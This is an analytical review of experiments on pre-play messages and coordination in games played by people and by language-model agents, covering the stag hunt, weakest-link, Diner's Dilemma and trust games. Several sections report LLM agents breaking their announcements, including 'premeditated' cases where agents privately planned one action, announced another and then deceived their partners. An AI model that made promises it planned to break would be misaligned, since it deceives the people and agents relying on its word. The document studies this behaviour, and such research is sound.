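If the reported 52.2% is the share of individual choices that were stag, all four models hunted stag together in about 45% of rounds, compared with 7% if they had chosen independently at that rate. If it is instead the share of rounds in which all four hunted stag, about 75% of individual choices were stag, and independent choices at that rate would have led all four to hunt stag in 32% of rounds. On either reading, the groups tended to succeed or fail as a whole, and a model that hunted stag averaged at least 7 points, more than twice the safe payoff.

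Repeated play probably explains part of this clustering, because models see what the others did in earlier rounds. After a failed first round, hunting hare is a sensible response, and it gives everyone else a reason to do the same. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from one family may also share habits that help them coordinate. The data fit this, but the groups consisted of two pairs rather than four copies of one model, so each pair also had to coordinate with the other.

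### What else differed between the conditions

Mixed groups scored 0% without messages, which Madmoun and Lahlou take as evidence that language models have no innate ability to coordinate in this setting. Their prompts may have contributed to this result. The prompt for the game without messages includes an instruction to analyse "the risk of coordination failure" and describes the hare outcome as safe and low-risk. In the game with messages, the action prompt also describes hare as safe but doesn't mention coordination failure, and it follows a message prompt that encourages the model to coordinate.

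The prompts also differ on the length of the game. The silent template specifies ten rounds, although the listed rules specify three, and the templates with messages specify no length. A longer game should, if anything, make models more willing to try for the stag early, because they would benefit from success over more rounds. This difference is therefore unlikely to explain the 0%.

The jump from 0% to 96.7% is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but it combines the effects of the words the models received, the instruction to think about coordinating, and the removal of a warning. The distinction may matter, because in Charness's experiments with people in Barcelona, much of the benefit came from having a message stage at all. A useful control would have each model write its word under the same prompts but deliver none of the words to the others. If cooperation stayed near 97%, the models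 would have been responding to the instructions, whereas a fall back towards zero would mean they had needed to hear from each other.

Models also made opposite errors in the silent stag hunt and the cat-and-dog game, so neither "too cautious" nor "too trusting" describes them well overall. In the stag hunt, mixed groups played safe when they could all have gained from taking a risk. In the cat-and-dog game, many models took a risk that the odds didn't justify. Each game's wording may matter. Hunting hare is presented as a guaranteed gain, while removing the wall is presented as a loss of 5, which Hayler and colleagues found models were strongly averse to taking.

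### The same word in a public goods game

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a game where keeping a promise can leave a player with fewer tokens. Each of four players receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally. Players can then spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent takes three from the target.

When the multiplier was 1.6, communication raised contributions from 48% to 71% but reduced the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token contributed, so they earn more by keeping everything, whatever the others do. A promise to contribute therefore fails Farrell's test, like a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

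Payoffs fell even though contributions rose, which should have made the group richer because every token in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens. If the percentages are shares of the 20 tokens, each player should have earned about 258 tokens over ten rounds without messages and 285 with them, before any punishment. The actual payoffs were lower by about 73 and 158. Under the rules, only punishment could explain these gaps, so the losses from it must have roughly doubled when the models could talk. Models that announced a contribution and then contributed less may have provoked the others, but the totals aren't enough to confirm this.

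When the multiplier was 4.0, contributions with messages reached 100% and payoffs rose. This looks like the same dilemma with higher stakes, but the incentives are different. With four players and a multiplier of 4, a contributor gets back exactly one token for each token put in. Leaving punishment aside, a player's own payoff doesn't depend on what that player contributes:

payoff = 20 + (total contributed by the other three)

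Nobody gains or loses by keeping a promise to contribute, so every combination of contributions is a Nash equilibrium. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 80 a round instead of 20. Messages only have to get the models to choose what is better for the group without losing anything themselves. That is much easier than getting them to give up 60% of every token, and easier even than the stag hunt, where a player who trusts the wrong partners loses 3 points.

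Madmoun and Lahlou use this second version in the appendix to check whether the results hold for stronger models. With GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, cooperation was 0% without messages and 100% with them, and the average payoff rose from 192.1 to 480.0. They conclude that social dilemmas remain hard for frontier models without explicit communication. But a player loses nothing by contributing at this multiplier, so the game isn't a social dilemma in the usual sense. The check also provides no direct evidence about the stag hunt.

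Its payoffs are puzzling too. Players who contributed fully for ten rounds would earn 800, not 480, unless they also punished each other heavily. Six rounds of full contributions would pay exactly 480. Without messages, the payoff of 192.1 is close to the 200 that players would earn by contributing nothing for ten rounds. If the two games had different lengths, the payoffs don't accurately measure the gain, although the cooperation rates would still show a large effect.

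The main comparison in the paper is between talk and learning from experience. To learn from experience, models first played simpler games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson, which the experimenters added to the models' prompts. Some lessons were pessimistic, including one drawn from three rounds of a four-player prisoner's dilemma that recommended defecting from the first round. The full sequence of games reduced payoffs by 27.4% in the public goods game with punishment.

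Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that simple communication may be more reliable than such training for coordination problems. But the evidence for communication comes mostly from the stag hunt, while the evidence against training comes from the public goods game. In that game, with a multiplier of 1.6, communication reduced payoffs by 31%, slightly more than the training did. The contrast seems to depend at least as much on the game as on the method.

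### Newer models, fewer players

The four models in the stag hunt date from 2024, and newer models don't always need a message to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested several models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT, in a two-player stag hunt without communication, and they hunted stag at high rates. The experimenters then gave each model a score for how similar its partner was to it. Cooperation was already high, so high scores could raise it only a little, and the scores mattered mainly when they were low. Claude hunted stag less often when told the similarity was below 80% than when told nothing, but it still did so at least half the time even at 0%.

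These results are evidence that language models have some ability to coordinate without messages. They are consistent with the 0% in the four-player game, because coordinating with three partners is harder than coordinating with one. If each of three partners is 65% likely to hunt stag, the chance that all of them do is 27%, below the 30% that the four-player game requires. A model could judge its partners identically in both games and reasonably hunt stag with one partner but hare with three.

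The reaction to similarity scores also fits the gap between mixed and same-family groups. A model that expects a different kind of model to reason differently has more reason for doubt. That expectation has some basis even when models can talk at length. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested whether separate instances of language models, with no shared memory or training for the task, could coordinate through text in a signalling game. Across seven current models and 300 pairs of words, instances of the same model could generally coordinate when they could write freely, though some models were much more reliable than others. Pairs of different models consistently did worse.

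In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, by contrast, a one-word message reduced the gap between mixed and same-family groups from 52 percentage points to about 3. The stag hunt requires a much simpler shared language than the signalling game, because the models choose between two actions already named in the instructions, and "stag" means the same thing to all of them.

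## Language models in the weakest-link game

In the weakest-link game, players have to agree on one of several effort levels, whereas in a stag hunt there is only one risky action to announce. A group that misses the best equilibrium can get stuck at any lower level of effort, and large groups of people who can't communicate usually end up near the lowest.

### What messages do for people

In the original experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, each person in groups of 14 to 16 chose an effort from 1 to 7 in each round and then learned the group's lowest choice. Within a few rounds, at least one person in each of these groups was choosing 1. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes such patterns to strategic uncertainty and notes that the traditional refinements of Nash equilibrium don't explain them.

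Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, tested whether messages could prevent the slide toward low effort. Groups of nine played eight rounds. As in the invented example at the start of this report, each player scored twice the group's lowest effort minus their own effort. Each point was worth 10 cents, and 60 cents was added each round. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30 a round, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

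In the sessions with messages, each of the nine players sent a number from 1 to 7 before each round, and a screen showed how many players had sent each number.

| | Silence | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Sessions** | 4 | 8 |
| **Players choosing 7 in the first round** | About 80% | About 80% |
| **Sessions with a majority choosing 7 at the end** | 0 | 6 |
| **Average earnings over eight rounds (maximum $10.40)** | About $4.40 | About $7.60 |

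The silent groups started well, but if nine people each choose 7 with 80% probability, all nine do so only 13% of the time. In three of the four silent sessions, one person chose 1 in the first round, and the others soon lowered their effort. These groups earned less per player than the $5.60 each would have made if everyone had chosen 1 throughout.

Messages made no detectable difference in the first round. They helped in later rounds, which Blume and Ortmann take as a possible sign that players used them to negotiate. Messages may also have helped because the feedback was limited. After each round, players learned only their own payoff and the lowest choice, so without messages they couldn't tell whether one player or eight had chosen 1. The messages showed how many players were still aiming for 7.

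Talk did not always work. One group with messages fell to the worst equilibrium, and another settled around 4 and 5. In both, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number. One of the eight groups with messages earned an average of only $3.90, less than any silent group. Counting a group as successful when a majority chose 7 is also generous, because one low choice sets everyone's reward. Only one group chose 7 unanimously in all eight rounds. With so few groups, the difference between zero successes out of four without messages and six out of eight with them is only weakly significant (*p* = 0.061).

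Blume and Ortmann also tested a game in which the reward depended on the group's median effort, so one low choice did no harm. Messages in this game raised the share of players who chose 7 in the first round from 29% to 54%. In the weakest-link sessions without messages, most players already chose 7 at first, which left less room for improvement.

### Plan, announce, act and rate

Shi and colleagues had language models play a weakest-link game in which five players each chose an effort from 0 to 5. In the main groups, all five agents ran the same model, either GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick. Each round had four steps.

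1. Each agent privately wrote down the effort it intended to choose, what it would announce and how it would react to the others.
2. The agents announced their efforts one after another in a fixed order, each with a short message. Each agent saw the announcements made before its own.
3. After seeing all the announcements, each agent privately chose its effort.
4. Each agent saw what everyone had announced, chosen and earned. It then gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 and a brief assessment, which the program added to its next planning prompt.

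Each model played 20 trials of each game, with ten rounds per trial, for a total of 1,000 individual choices per model and game. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a companion study by the same group, agents make their promises simultaneously and play only once.

The prompts may encourage agents to think about lying. In the planning prompt, agents must give their intended action and their public announcement as separate items. In the final prompt, they must give their "ACTUAL action" and are told that this choice is private and determines their "real payoff". A person reading these instructions might well conclude that the experimenter expected the announcement and the action to differ.

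### A two-thirds threshold

The payoff rule is

payoff = 3 × (lowest effort in the group) − 2 × (own effort)

If all five agents choose the same effort *k*, each earns *k*, so each earns 5 in the best equilibrium. An agent that chooses 5 while another chooses 0 loses 10.

Raising effort by one unit always subtracts 2 from a player's payoff, and adds 3 only if all four others choose at least the higher level. If *P* is the probability that all four do so, the expected gain is 3*P* − 2, which is positive only when *P* is above 2/3. If the others decide independently and each reaches the higher level with probability *q*, then *q*⁴ must be above 2/3, so *q* must be above about 0.90.

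The same test applies at every level. An agent should choose the highest effort that all four others are more than two-thirds likely to match or exceed. Suppose an agent is certain that the others will all choose at least 2, but only 60% sure that they will all choose at least 3. It should choose 2, even though everyone would prefer that all five choose 5.

Blume and Ortmann's game is about equally demanding, since each of the eight others must be about 92% likely to match the higher effort.

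High effort is therefore worthwhile only if promises are very reliable. If each of the other four agents independently falls short of its announcement even 10% of the time, high effort is a slightly bad bet.

### Honest agents in a poor equilibrium

The three models produced very different results in the weakest-link game.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean payoff** | 5.00 | 2.44 | 0.62 |
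| **Mean payoff, first round → last round** | 5.00 → 5.00 | 2.08 → 2.65 | 0.38 → 0.64 |
| **Announcements broken** | 0% | 25.0% | 15.3% |
| **Announcements broken, first round → last round** | 0% → 0% | 72% → 10% | 57% → 11% |
| **Mean trust score** | 4.99 | 3.69 | 3.74 |

Claude agents planned an effort of 5, announced it and chose it every time. GPT agents followed their announcements more often than Llama agents did but earned about a quarter as much. They would have earned more if everyone had chosen an effort of 1 in every round.

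GPT agents also became much more honest without earning much more. They failed to follow 57% of their announcements in the first round and 1% in the fourth, while their average earnings rose from 0.38 to 0.64.

An agent that announces 1 and chooses 1 is honest. If all five agents do this, they are in equilibrium, and none of them can gain by raising its effort alone. Accurate announcements may help keep the group there, since each agent can be confident that the others will choose 1. Trust scores don't distinguish this outcome from coordination on the efficient equilibrium, because the scale defines a score of 5 as "reliably follows through", and an agent that reliably announces and chooses 1 meets that definition.

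The published payoffs put an upper limit on the lowest effort in each group. The agent with the lowest effort earns a payoff equal to that effort (if it chooses 2, it gets 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2), and nobody in the group can earn more. The highest payoff any GPT agent received was 3, so in 200 rounds no GPT group had a lowest effort above 3. For Llama, the limit was 4.

Broken promises may also have held the groups back. In the last round, GPT agents broke 11% of their announcements and Llama agents 10%. If every break meant choosing less than announced and breaks were independent, the other four agents would all keep their word 63% of the time in a GPT group and 66% in a Llama group. Both are slightly below the two-thirds probability an agent needs to justify a higher effort. This comparison is rough, because the breaks may have been concentrated in a few groups and the published rates don't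 show their direction or size. An agent that announces 5 and chooses 4 is counted the same as one that announces 5 and chooses 0.

### The same models at a restaurant

The same models behaved very differently in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Switching from cheap to expensive gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment and adds 1.2 to their share of the bill, so each diner gains 3.8 by switching, whatever the others order. But each ends up with 2 if everyone orders the expensive dish and 3 if everyone orders the cheap one. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to order the cheap dish fails Farrell's test.

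GPT agents went against 96.7% of their announcements in this game, usually by announcing the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. They gave one another an average trust score of 1.17 out of 5. Their announcements were close to babbling, since nearly every agent said the same thing in every round and hardly any agent believed it.

Llama agents departed from their announcements even more often, 98.4% of the time, but in the opposite direction. They announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 on average, almost the best result the group could achieve. Agents that often break their commitments are therefore not necessarily exploiting each other.

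Shi and colleagues tested four other games. In the public goods game, each agent has five tokens, the multiplier is 1.5 and there is no punishment. In the fishing game, the lake collapses if the five agents catch more than 15 fish in total. In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets 0 and the others get 1, but everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers. In the El Farol game, agents who go to the bar gain 10 each if fewer than half of the group goes and lose 5 otherwise, while those who stay at home get 0. The table gives the share of broken announcements, with the mean payoff in brackets.

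| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakest link** | 15.3% (0.62) | 0% (5.00) | 25.0% (2.44) | 5.00 |
| **Public goods** | 25.5% (5.15) | 19.8% (5.59) | 87.6% (5.38) | 7.50 |
| **Diner's Dilemma** | 96.7% (2.00) | 26.7% (2.00) | 98.4% (2.99) | 3.00 |
| **Fishing** | 74.2% (1.12) | 53.8% (1.15) | 10.1% (2.05) | 3.00 |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 29.2% (−0.73) | 61.9% (−1.39) | 65.7% (−0.38) | 0.80 |
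| **El Farol** | 49.3% (−0.88) | 36.6% (0.71) | 98.6% (0.01) | 4.00 |

Consistent with the theory, GPT and Claude broke their announcements least often in the weakest-link game, where a player gains by keeping a promise that the others believe. Llama, however, was most honest in the fishing game, where an agent can gain by catching more than it announced.

In the public goods game, agents also became more honest without reaching an efficient outcome. GPT and Claude agents both broke nearly all of their announcements in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. The payoffs imply that by the last round GPT agents were contributing almost nothing, and mostly announcing this truthfully, while Claude agents were contributing about two of their five tokens.

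In the volunteer's dilemma, a believable promise to volunteer can make the outcome worse. An agent that expects someone else to volunteer does better by not volunteering, so the promise gives other agents a reason not to volunteer. In the first round, Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements, and every agent in all 20 groups lost 5. Nearly all of them must therefore have announced that they would volunteer, and none of them can have done so.

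### What "premeditated" measures

Shi and colleagues compare the action in an agent's private plan, the action it announces and its final action to find out whether it planned to break its announcement or decided to do so at the last moment. An agent has broken its commitment if its final action differs from the announced one. The break counts as premeditated if the announcement already differed from the plan.

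By this measure, almost all of GPT's broken announcements in the Diner's Dilemma were premeditated. GPT agents wrote privately that they would order the expensive dish, announced the cheap one and then ordered the expensive one. In the volunteer's dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT's broken announcements were premeditated, so the agents seem to have changed their plans after announcing them. In the weakest-link game, the published figures imply a rate of about 75% for both GPT and Llama.

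The measure is less clear in the weakest-link game than in the Diner's Dilemma. Suppose an agent plans an effort of 2, hears three others announce 5 and announces 5 too. If it then loses confidence and chooses 2, it counts as having broken its word with premeditation, although it may have meant what it said. If it keeps its word and chooses 5, it counts as having "planned to lie" under the paper's classification.

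With six possible efforts, an agent might plan 5, announce 4 and choose 3. The paper's text excludes this case from the premeditated ones because the plan didn't predict the final action, but its formula includes it. The sums of the published percentages suggest that the formula was used, so the 75% may be too high. This can't happen with two actions, because an agent whose plan and announcement differ can depart from the announcement only by following the plan.

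The program also shows each agent its private plan again before it announces and before it acts, which probably makes the agent more likely to follow the plan. Shi and colleagues caution that the written plan may not reflect the process that produces the model's choice.

### One different model in the group

Shi and colleagues also grouped one agent with four that ran a different model, and had the lone agent announce either first or last. The table shows the lone agent's mean payoff in the weakest-link game. The last column gives the payoff when all five agents run the majority's model.

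| Lone agent | Other four agents | Lone agent speaks first | Lone agent speaks last | All five run the majority's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT** | Claude | 3.79 | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| **Llama** | Claude | 3.87 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| **Claude** | Llama | 2.29 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| **GPT** | Llama | 1.82 | 1.33 | 2.44 |
| **Claude** | GPT | 1.45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| **Llama** | GPT | −0.06 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

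The lone agent's payoff was always within 0.4 of the majority's, and Shi and colleagues conclude that mixing models creates little exploitation in this game. But every player's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so two players' payoffs can differ only by twice the difference between their efforts. A small gap therefore means that the agents chose similar efforts, which may all have been low. When one GPT agent joined four Claude agents and spoke first, the Claude agents' payoff fell from 5.00 to 3.84, even though the GPT agent earned no more than they did.

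The order of speaking seems to matter. Groups of four Claude agents and one other agent did better when the other agent spoke last. A lone Claude agent among GPT agents did better when it spoke first. Both results fit the idea that an early announcement of high effort encourages later speakers, though a lone Claude agent among Llama agents did slightly better when it spoke last. These comparisons are the study's most direct evidence that announcements affect play, because only the speaking order changes. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

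Claude's honesty also depended on its partners. Among other Claude agents, it never went back on an announcement. Among four GPT agents, its reported deception rate was 60% when it spoke first and 13% when it spoke last. Prudence may explain only part of the higher rate. An agent that speaks first may announce a high effort, hear the others announce low ones and lower its own, but more than half of these cases counted as premeditated.

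Mixed groups had much larger payoff gaps in the Diner's Dilemma. When one Llama agent spoke first among four GPT agents, the Llama agent averaged 0.82 and the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among Claude agents, the Llama agent averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gaps were wider when the Llama agent spoke last. Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to Llama treating an announcement as a commitment and ordering the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk.

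The explanation fits the GPT groups better than the Claude groups. If the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish, Llama's average of 0.02 implies that it ordered the cheap one in about 52% of rounds, and the Claude agents' average matches this. But the Claude agents' deception rate was only 14%, so they usually told Llama truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. Llama often ordered the cheap one anyway, as it did in all-Llama groups. It also lost less to GPT agents, even though their deception rate was 79%. Llama may simply order the cheap dish more often than other models do, regardless of the messages it receives.

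The results for groups with two minority agents are less reliable. In the published table, two Llama agents earn 2.85 more than three GPT agents in the Diner's Dilemma, which reverses the result for a single Llama agent. This would require the GPT agents to order the cheap dish much more often than the Llama agents, so the entry may be an error and needs checking.

### No silent groups for comparison

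The study's main limitation is that agents made announcements in every condition, so the results can't show how much of Claude's success or GPT's failure was due to talk.

In Blume and Ortmann's experiment, about 80% of people chose 7 in the first round, both in the sessions with messages and in the silent ones. If Blume and Ortmann had run only the sessions with messages, they might have credited the messages for that rate.

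Claude's agents might well have reached the best equilibrium without announcements. They planned an effort of 5 in every round, including the first, before they had received any announcements. However, the prospect of announcements may have led them to plan a higher effort than they would have without any communication.

Other models have reached high efforts in a similar game, apparently without announcements. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models in a ten-player version with efforts from 0 to 10. The payoff was again twice the lowest effort minus the player's own. In this game, 64% of play came close to the efficient outcome. Kumar and colleagues describe a standard procedure in which agents read the rules and then return a decision, and they mention no message stage.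 Across all six games in the study, prompting agents to reason about what others were thinking moved play slightly closer to the efficient outcome.

A silent version of the experiment by Shi and colleagues would remove only the announcements and keep the private plan, the final choice and the feedback after each round. Agents could still rate how likely the others were to choose a high effort. The comparison might show no difference for Claude, because its payoff can't rise above 5, but it would be more informative for GPT. If silent GPT groups earned less than 0.62, talk was helping despite the poor result. If they earned more, the announcements may have helped the agents settle on a low effort.

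## What a message changes in a model's choice

A message stage can affect play even if nobody learns anything from the messages, as Charness's stag hunts in Barcelona suggested. Writing or reading a message could itself change what a player does next. Researchers have varied the text to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of having a message at all.

### Ready-made promises and people's own words

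*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied promises in a trust game. Player A can stay out, which gives both players $5, or go in. If A goes in, player B decides whether to roll a die. If B doesn't roll, B gets $14 and A gets nothing. If B rolls, B gets $10 and A gets $12, unless the die shows a 1, in which case A gets nothing. A therefore gets $10 on average when B rolls. B earns $4 more by not rolling, so a promise to roll fails Farrell's test.

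In one version, B could write A any message before A decided. In a follow-up, *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), B chose between a blank sheet of paper and one with the words "I promise to choose Roll."

| | No message | Ready-made promise or blank sheet | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A goes in** | 56% | 52% | 74% |
| **B chooses to roll** | 44% | 58% | 67% |
| **A goes in and B rolls** | 20% | 29% | 50% |

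The main difference was in how A players reacted. After a handwritten promise in B's own words, 92% of A players went in, compared with 56% after a printed one. A players who received a handwritten promise guessed on average that 66% of B players would roll, compared with 50% for those who received a printed one. B players kept 75% of handwritten promises and 61% of printed ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

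A handwritten promise may also be stronger evidence about its author than a printed one. When B players only had to pick a printed sheet, 85% promised to roll, compared with 57% when they had to think of the promise themselves. In another version of the free-text game, where staying out paid each player $7, 20 of the 24 B players who wrote a promise chose to roll, compared with 4 of the 25 who didn't. The instructions also differed slightly, because only those for the printed sheets stated explicitly that a promise was not binding.

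Charness and Dufwenberg explain the results by guilt. In their model, B feels bad about giving A less than A expected. If B thinks A puts the chance of a roll at *t*, B believes A expects 10*t* dollars. B's guilt from not rolling is then worth *g* × 10*t* dollars, where *g* measures how prone B is to guilt, and B rolls if this exceeds the $4 gained by not rolling. After a printed promise, A players put the chance of a roll at 50%, so a B player with a *g* of 0.75 who guesses this correctly would feel guilt worth $3.75 and wouldn't roll. After a handwritten promise, A players put the chance at 66%, so the same B player's guilt would be worth $4.95, enough to make B roll.

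Other experiments suggest that promises also influence the people who make them. *Promises as Commitments* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2012) replaced half of the messages in a trust game with an empty sheet. People who had written a promise were more trustworthy than those who hadn't, even when the promise never arrived. This could mean that writing a promise commits the writer, or that trustworthy people are more likely to write one. *Why do people keep their promises* (Vanberg, 2008) concludes that changed expectations can't explain the effect of promises and that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake.

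Ready-made messages often work much better in stag hunts, where a player whose promise is believed does best to keep it. They did so in Cooper and colleagues' experiment with two-way messages and in Charness's sessions with one-way messages. Charness, Feri and colleagues found the same contrast in games played on networks. Restricted messages were quite effective in a stag hunt. In an extended game whose efficient outcome was not an equilibrium, restricted messages had little effect, but free chat was effective.

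A fixed menu of messages may not help players coordinate in a stag hunt. Dugar and Shahriar (2018), in *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, found that messages limited to intentions didn't improve efficiency over silence in their stag hunts. When players could write anything, most gave a reason for choosing the efficient action. A reason may help because a bare announcement doesn't explain why the sender would take the risk.

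### Four small models in four games

Lorè and colleagues examined the effect of messages on language models in more detail than the studies described so far. They used one model each from the Qwen, Falcon, Granite and Gemma families. All four have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which makes them small by current standards. Pairs of agents running the same model played ten rounds of one of four games:

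- the stag hunt
- the prisoner's dilemma
- snowdrift, another name for chicken
- harmony, where one action is better whatever the partner does

The instructions gave each game six framings: a neutral interaction, or one between rival firms, companies negotiating environmental policy, friends, colleagues or nations. For each combination of model, game and framing, 100 pairs played with messages and 100 without, making 19,200 pairs in all.

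Before each action, agents in the message condition wrote one short sentence without seeing their partner's. They were told not to disclose their choice of action, for example by writing "I'll choose A". In Madmoun and Lahlou's test, by contrast, a model could broadcast the word "stag". The restriction may have made the messages less effective, since *Coordination and Cheap Talk* (Buyukboyaci and Kucuksenel, 2016) found that indirect messages had no effect on how often people took the risk in stag hunts.

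The main measure is how often an agent changes its action from one round to the next. Averaged over all models, games and framings, agents changed their action 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and less steady in five, all with framings that involved friends or colleagues.

In the stag hunt, action A is the risky choice that leads to the efficient equilibrium. Messages made play steadier in 14 of 24 combinations, 12 of which came from Qwen and Granite.

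| Stag hunt, silence → messages | Switching | Choices of A | Average payoff (maximum 5) | Framings with steadier play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen** | 93.3% → 10.1% | 47.9% → 92.4% | 2.61 → 4.57 | 6 of 6 |
| **Granite** | 80.5% → 14.7% | 57.2% → 85.7% | 2.40 → 4.22 | 6 of 6 |
| **Gemma** | 16.7% → 11.5% | 90.9% → 92.3% | 4.40 → 4.55 | 2 of 6 (less steady in 2) |
| **Falcon** | 25.1% → 24.6% | 86.5% → 86.2% | 4.12 → 4.14 | 0 of 6 |

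Across the four models, the share of rounds in which both agents chose A rose from 56% to 83%. This large gain in efficiency came almost entirely from two models.

### An unusual kind of failure

Without messages, Qwen and Granite did badly because they alternated between actions, not because they were too cautious. Across all four games, 91.5% of silent Qwen agents and 83.2% of silent Granite agents changed their action after every round. An agent that chose at random, with the same probabilities each time, would switch at most half the time on average, so these agents were following a pattern.

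The theory of cheap talk concerns players who avoid the risky action because they doubt their partner. In this stag hunt, the risky action, A, has the higher expected payoff if the partner is more than one-third likely to choose it too. Against a partner who alternates, and so chooses A half the time, the expected payoff is 2.5 for A and 2 for B, so doubt about the partner was no reason to choose B. Falcon and Gemma chose A about nine times in ten without any messages, so messages could improve little. The stag hunt with a safe payoff of 8 would be a much harder test.

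Harmony is even clearer evidence that doubt about the partner's choice wasn't the problem. Choosing A is best in that game whatever the partner does, yet in 591 of 600 silent Qwen pairs, both agents alternated between A and B throughout. In most of those pairs, the two agents chose the same option each round.

Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency not to repeat the latest action would produce this pattern, although they didn't test this. The format of the game could encourage such a tendency. An agent's replies during the game are all single letters in the silent condition, while in the message condition a sentence separates each letter from the next. Messages might therefore break up the alternation even if they had no strategic meaning.

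Less switching isn't necessarily an improvement. Messages moved play towards A in every game, by 18 to 23 percentage points. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent always earns more in the current round by choosing B, the share choosing A rose from 59% to 82%. The instructions always listed A first, and A was always the cooperative action, so messages may have made the models more cooperative in general or strengthened a preference for the first letter. Swapping the labels would help to distinguish these explanations, but Lorè and colleagues didn't do so.

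### Uncertainty and drift

A model can switch actions because it is unsure in each round or because its preference changes between rounds. Lorè and colleagues separate the two using the probabilities that the model gives to A and B just before it answers. If the probability of A is *p* in one round and *q* in the next, and the program draws each action independently, the chance of a switch is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = (*q* − *p*)² + [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]

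The squared term is drift, the change in the model's preference. The bracketed term is uncertainty, which is greatest when the model is split evenly between the two actions.

| Probability of A in two successive rounds | Drift | Uncertainty | Chance of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5, then 0.5** | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| **0.9, then 0.9** | 0 | 0.18 | 18% |
| **0.9, then 0.1** | 0.64 | 0.18 | 82% |

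A model whose probability of choosing an action falls from 0.9 to 0.1 between rounds has as strong a preference in each round as one that stays at 0.9, but it will probably switch actions. A message could therefore make play steadier either by strengthening the model's preference within each round or by keeping that preference on the same action across rounds.

### Replaying the same decision with different text

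To find out what the models were responding to, Lorè and colleagues replayed 38,400 decisions from games with messages, varying the text just before each choice and keeping the earlier game history the same. They showed either the partner's real message or the agent's own message presented as the partner's. They also used a few irrelevant facts, such as "The sky is blue", either labelled as unrelated text or presented as the partner's message.

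The table shows how many percentage points each text reduced the chance of a switch by, compared with deleting the message. A negative number means the text made a switch more likely.

| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Granite | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner's message** | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| **Own message, shown as the partner's** | 13.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| **Partner's message, shown as the agent's own** | 4.4 | 1.3 | −2.1 | −0.5 |
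| **Own message, shown as the agent's own** | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| **Irrelevant facts, labelled as unrelated** | 7.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| **Irrelevant facts, shown as the partner's message** | −8.2 | −0.5 | −10.9 | −6.4 |

Qwen responded to both the content and the apparent source of a message. A real message from the partner reduced switching by 21 points more than irrelevant facts presented in the same way. The same message had only about a third as much effect when the agent appeared to have written it.

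Yet Qwen's own message worked just as well as its partner's when the replay attributed it to the partner. The message had to be relevant and appear to come from the partner, but it didn't have to be in the partner's actual words. Since both agents ran the same model, their messages may have been very similar. The result is therefore weak evidence that Qwen learned anything about its partner's intentions.

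Irrelevant facts labelled as unrelated helped Falcon as much as a real message did, so the presence of some text seems to explain most of the immediate benefit. Gemma and Granite hardly responded to the latest message. But all four models switched more when text presented as the partner's message contained only irrelevant facts.

In Qwen, the partner's message reduced switching by 12.9 points, 8.7 from lower uncertainty and 4.2 from less drift. Irrelevant text labelled as unrelated reduced the uncertainty component by 6.4 points but the drift component by only 1.0. Almost any extra text may make Qwen less uncertain, while a relevant message also helps it keep the same preference from round to round. In Granite and Gemma, the partner's message reduced uncertainty but increased drift enough to cancel the benefit.

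These effects are small next to the original result. Messages reduced switching by 83 points for Qwen and 74 for Granite over whole games, but deleting the latest message raised it by only 13 points for Qwen and not at all for Granite. The replays started from games that messages had already made steady, and a model given a long run of A choices may continue it without the latest message. Lorè and colleagues suggest that Granite's steadiness depends on earlier messages, the agent's own writing or the accumulated history. The replays can't distinguish between these explanations because each changes only one piece of text.

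### Words that fit the partner's last move

In a second set of replays, Lorè and colleagues varied the partner's last action and the content of its message. The partner said either that it intended to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or that it would put its own score first. The table shows how much more switching, in percentage points, the self-serving message produced than the mutual-benefit one.

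| | Partner has just chosen A | Partner has just chosen B |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen** | +3.2 | −3.6 |
| **Falcon** | +39.8 | −0.8 |
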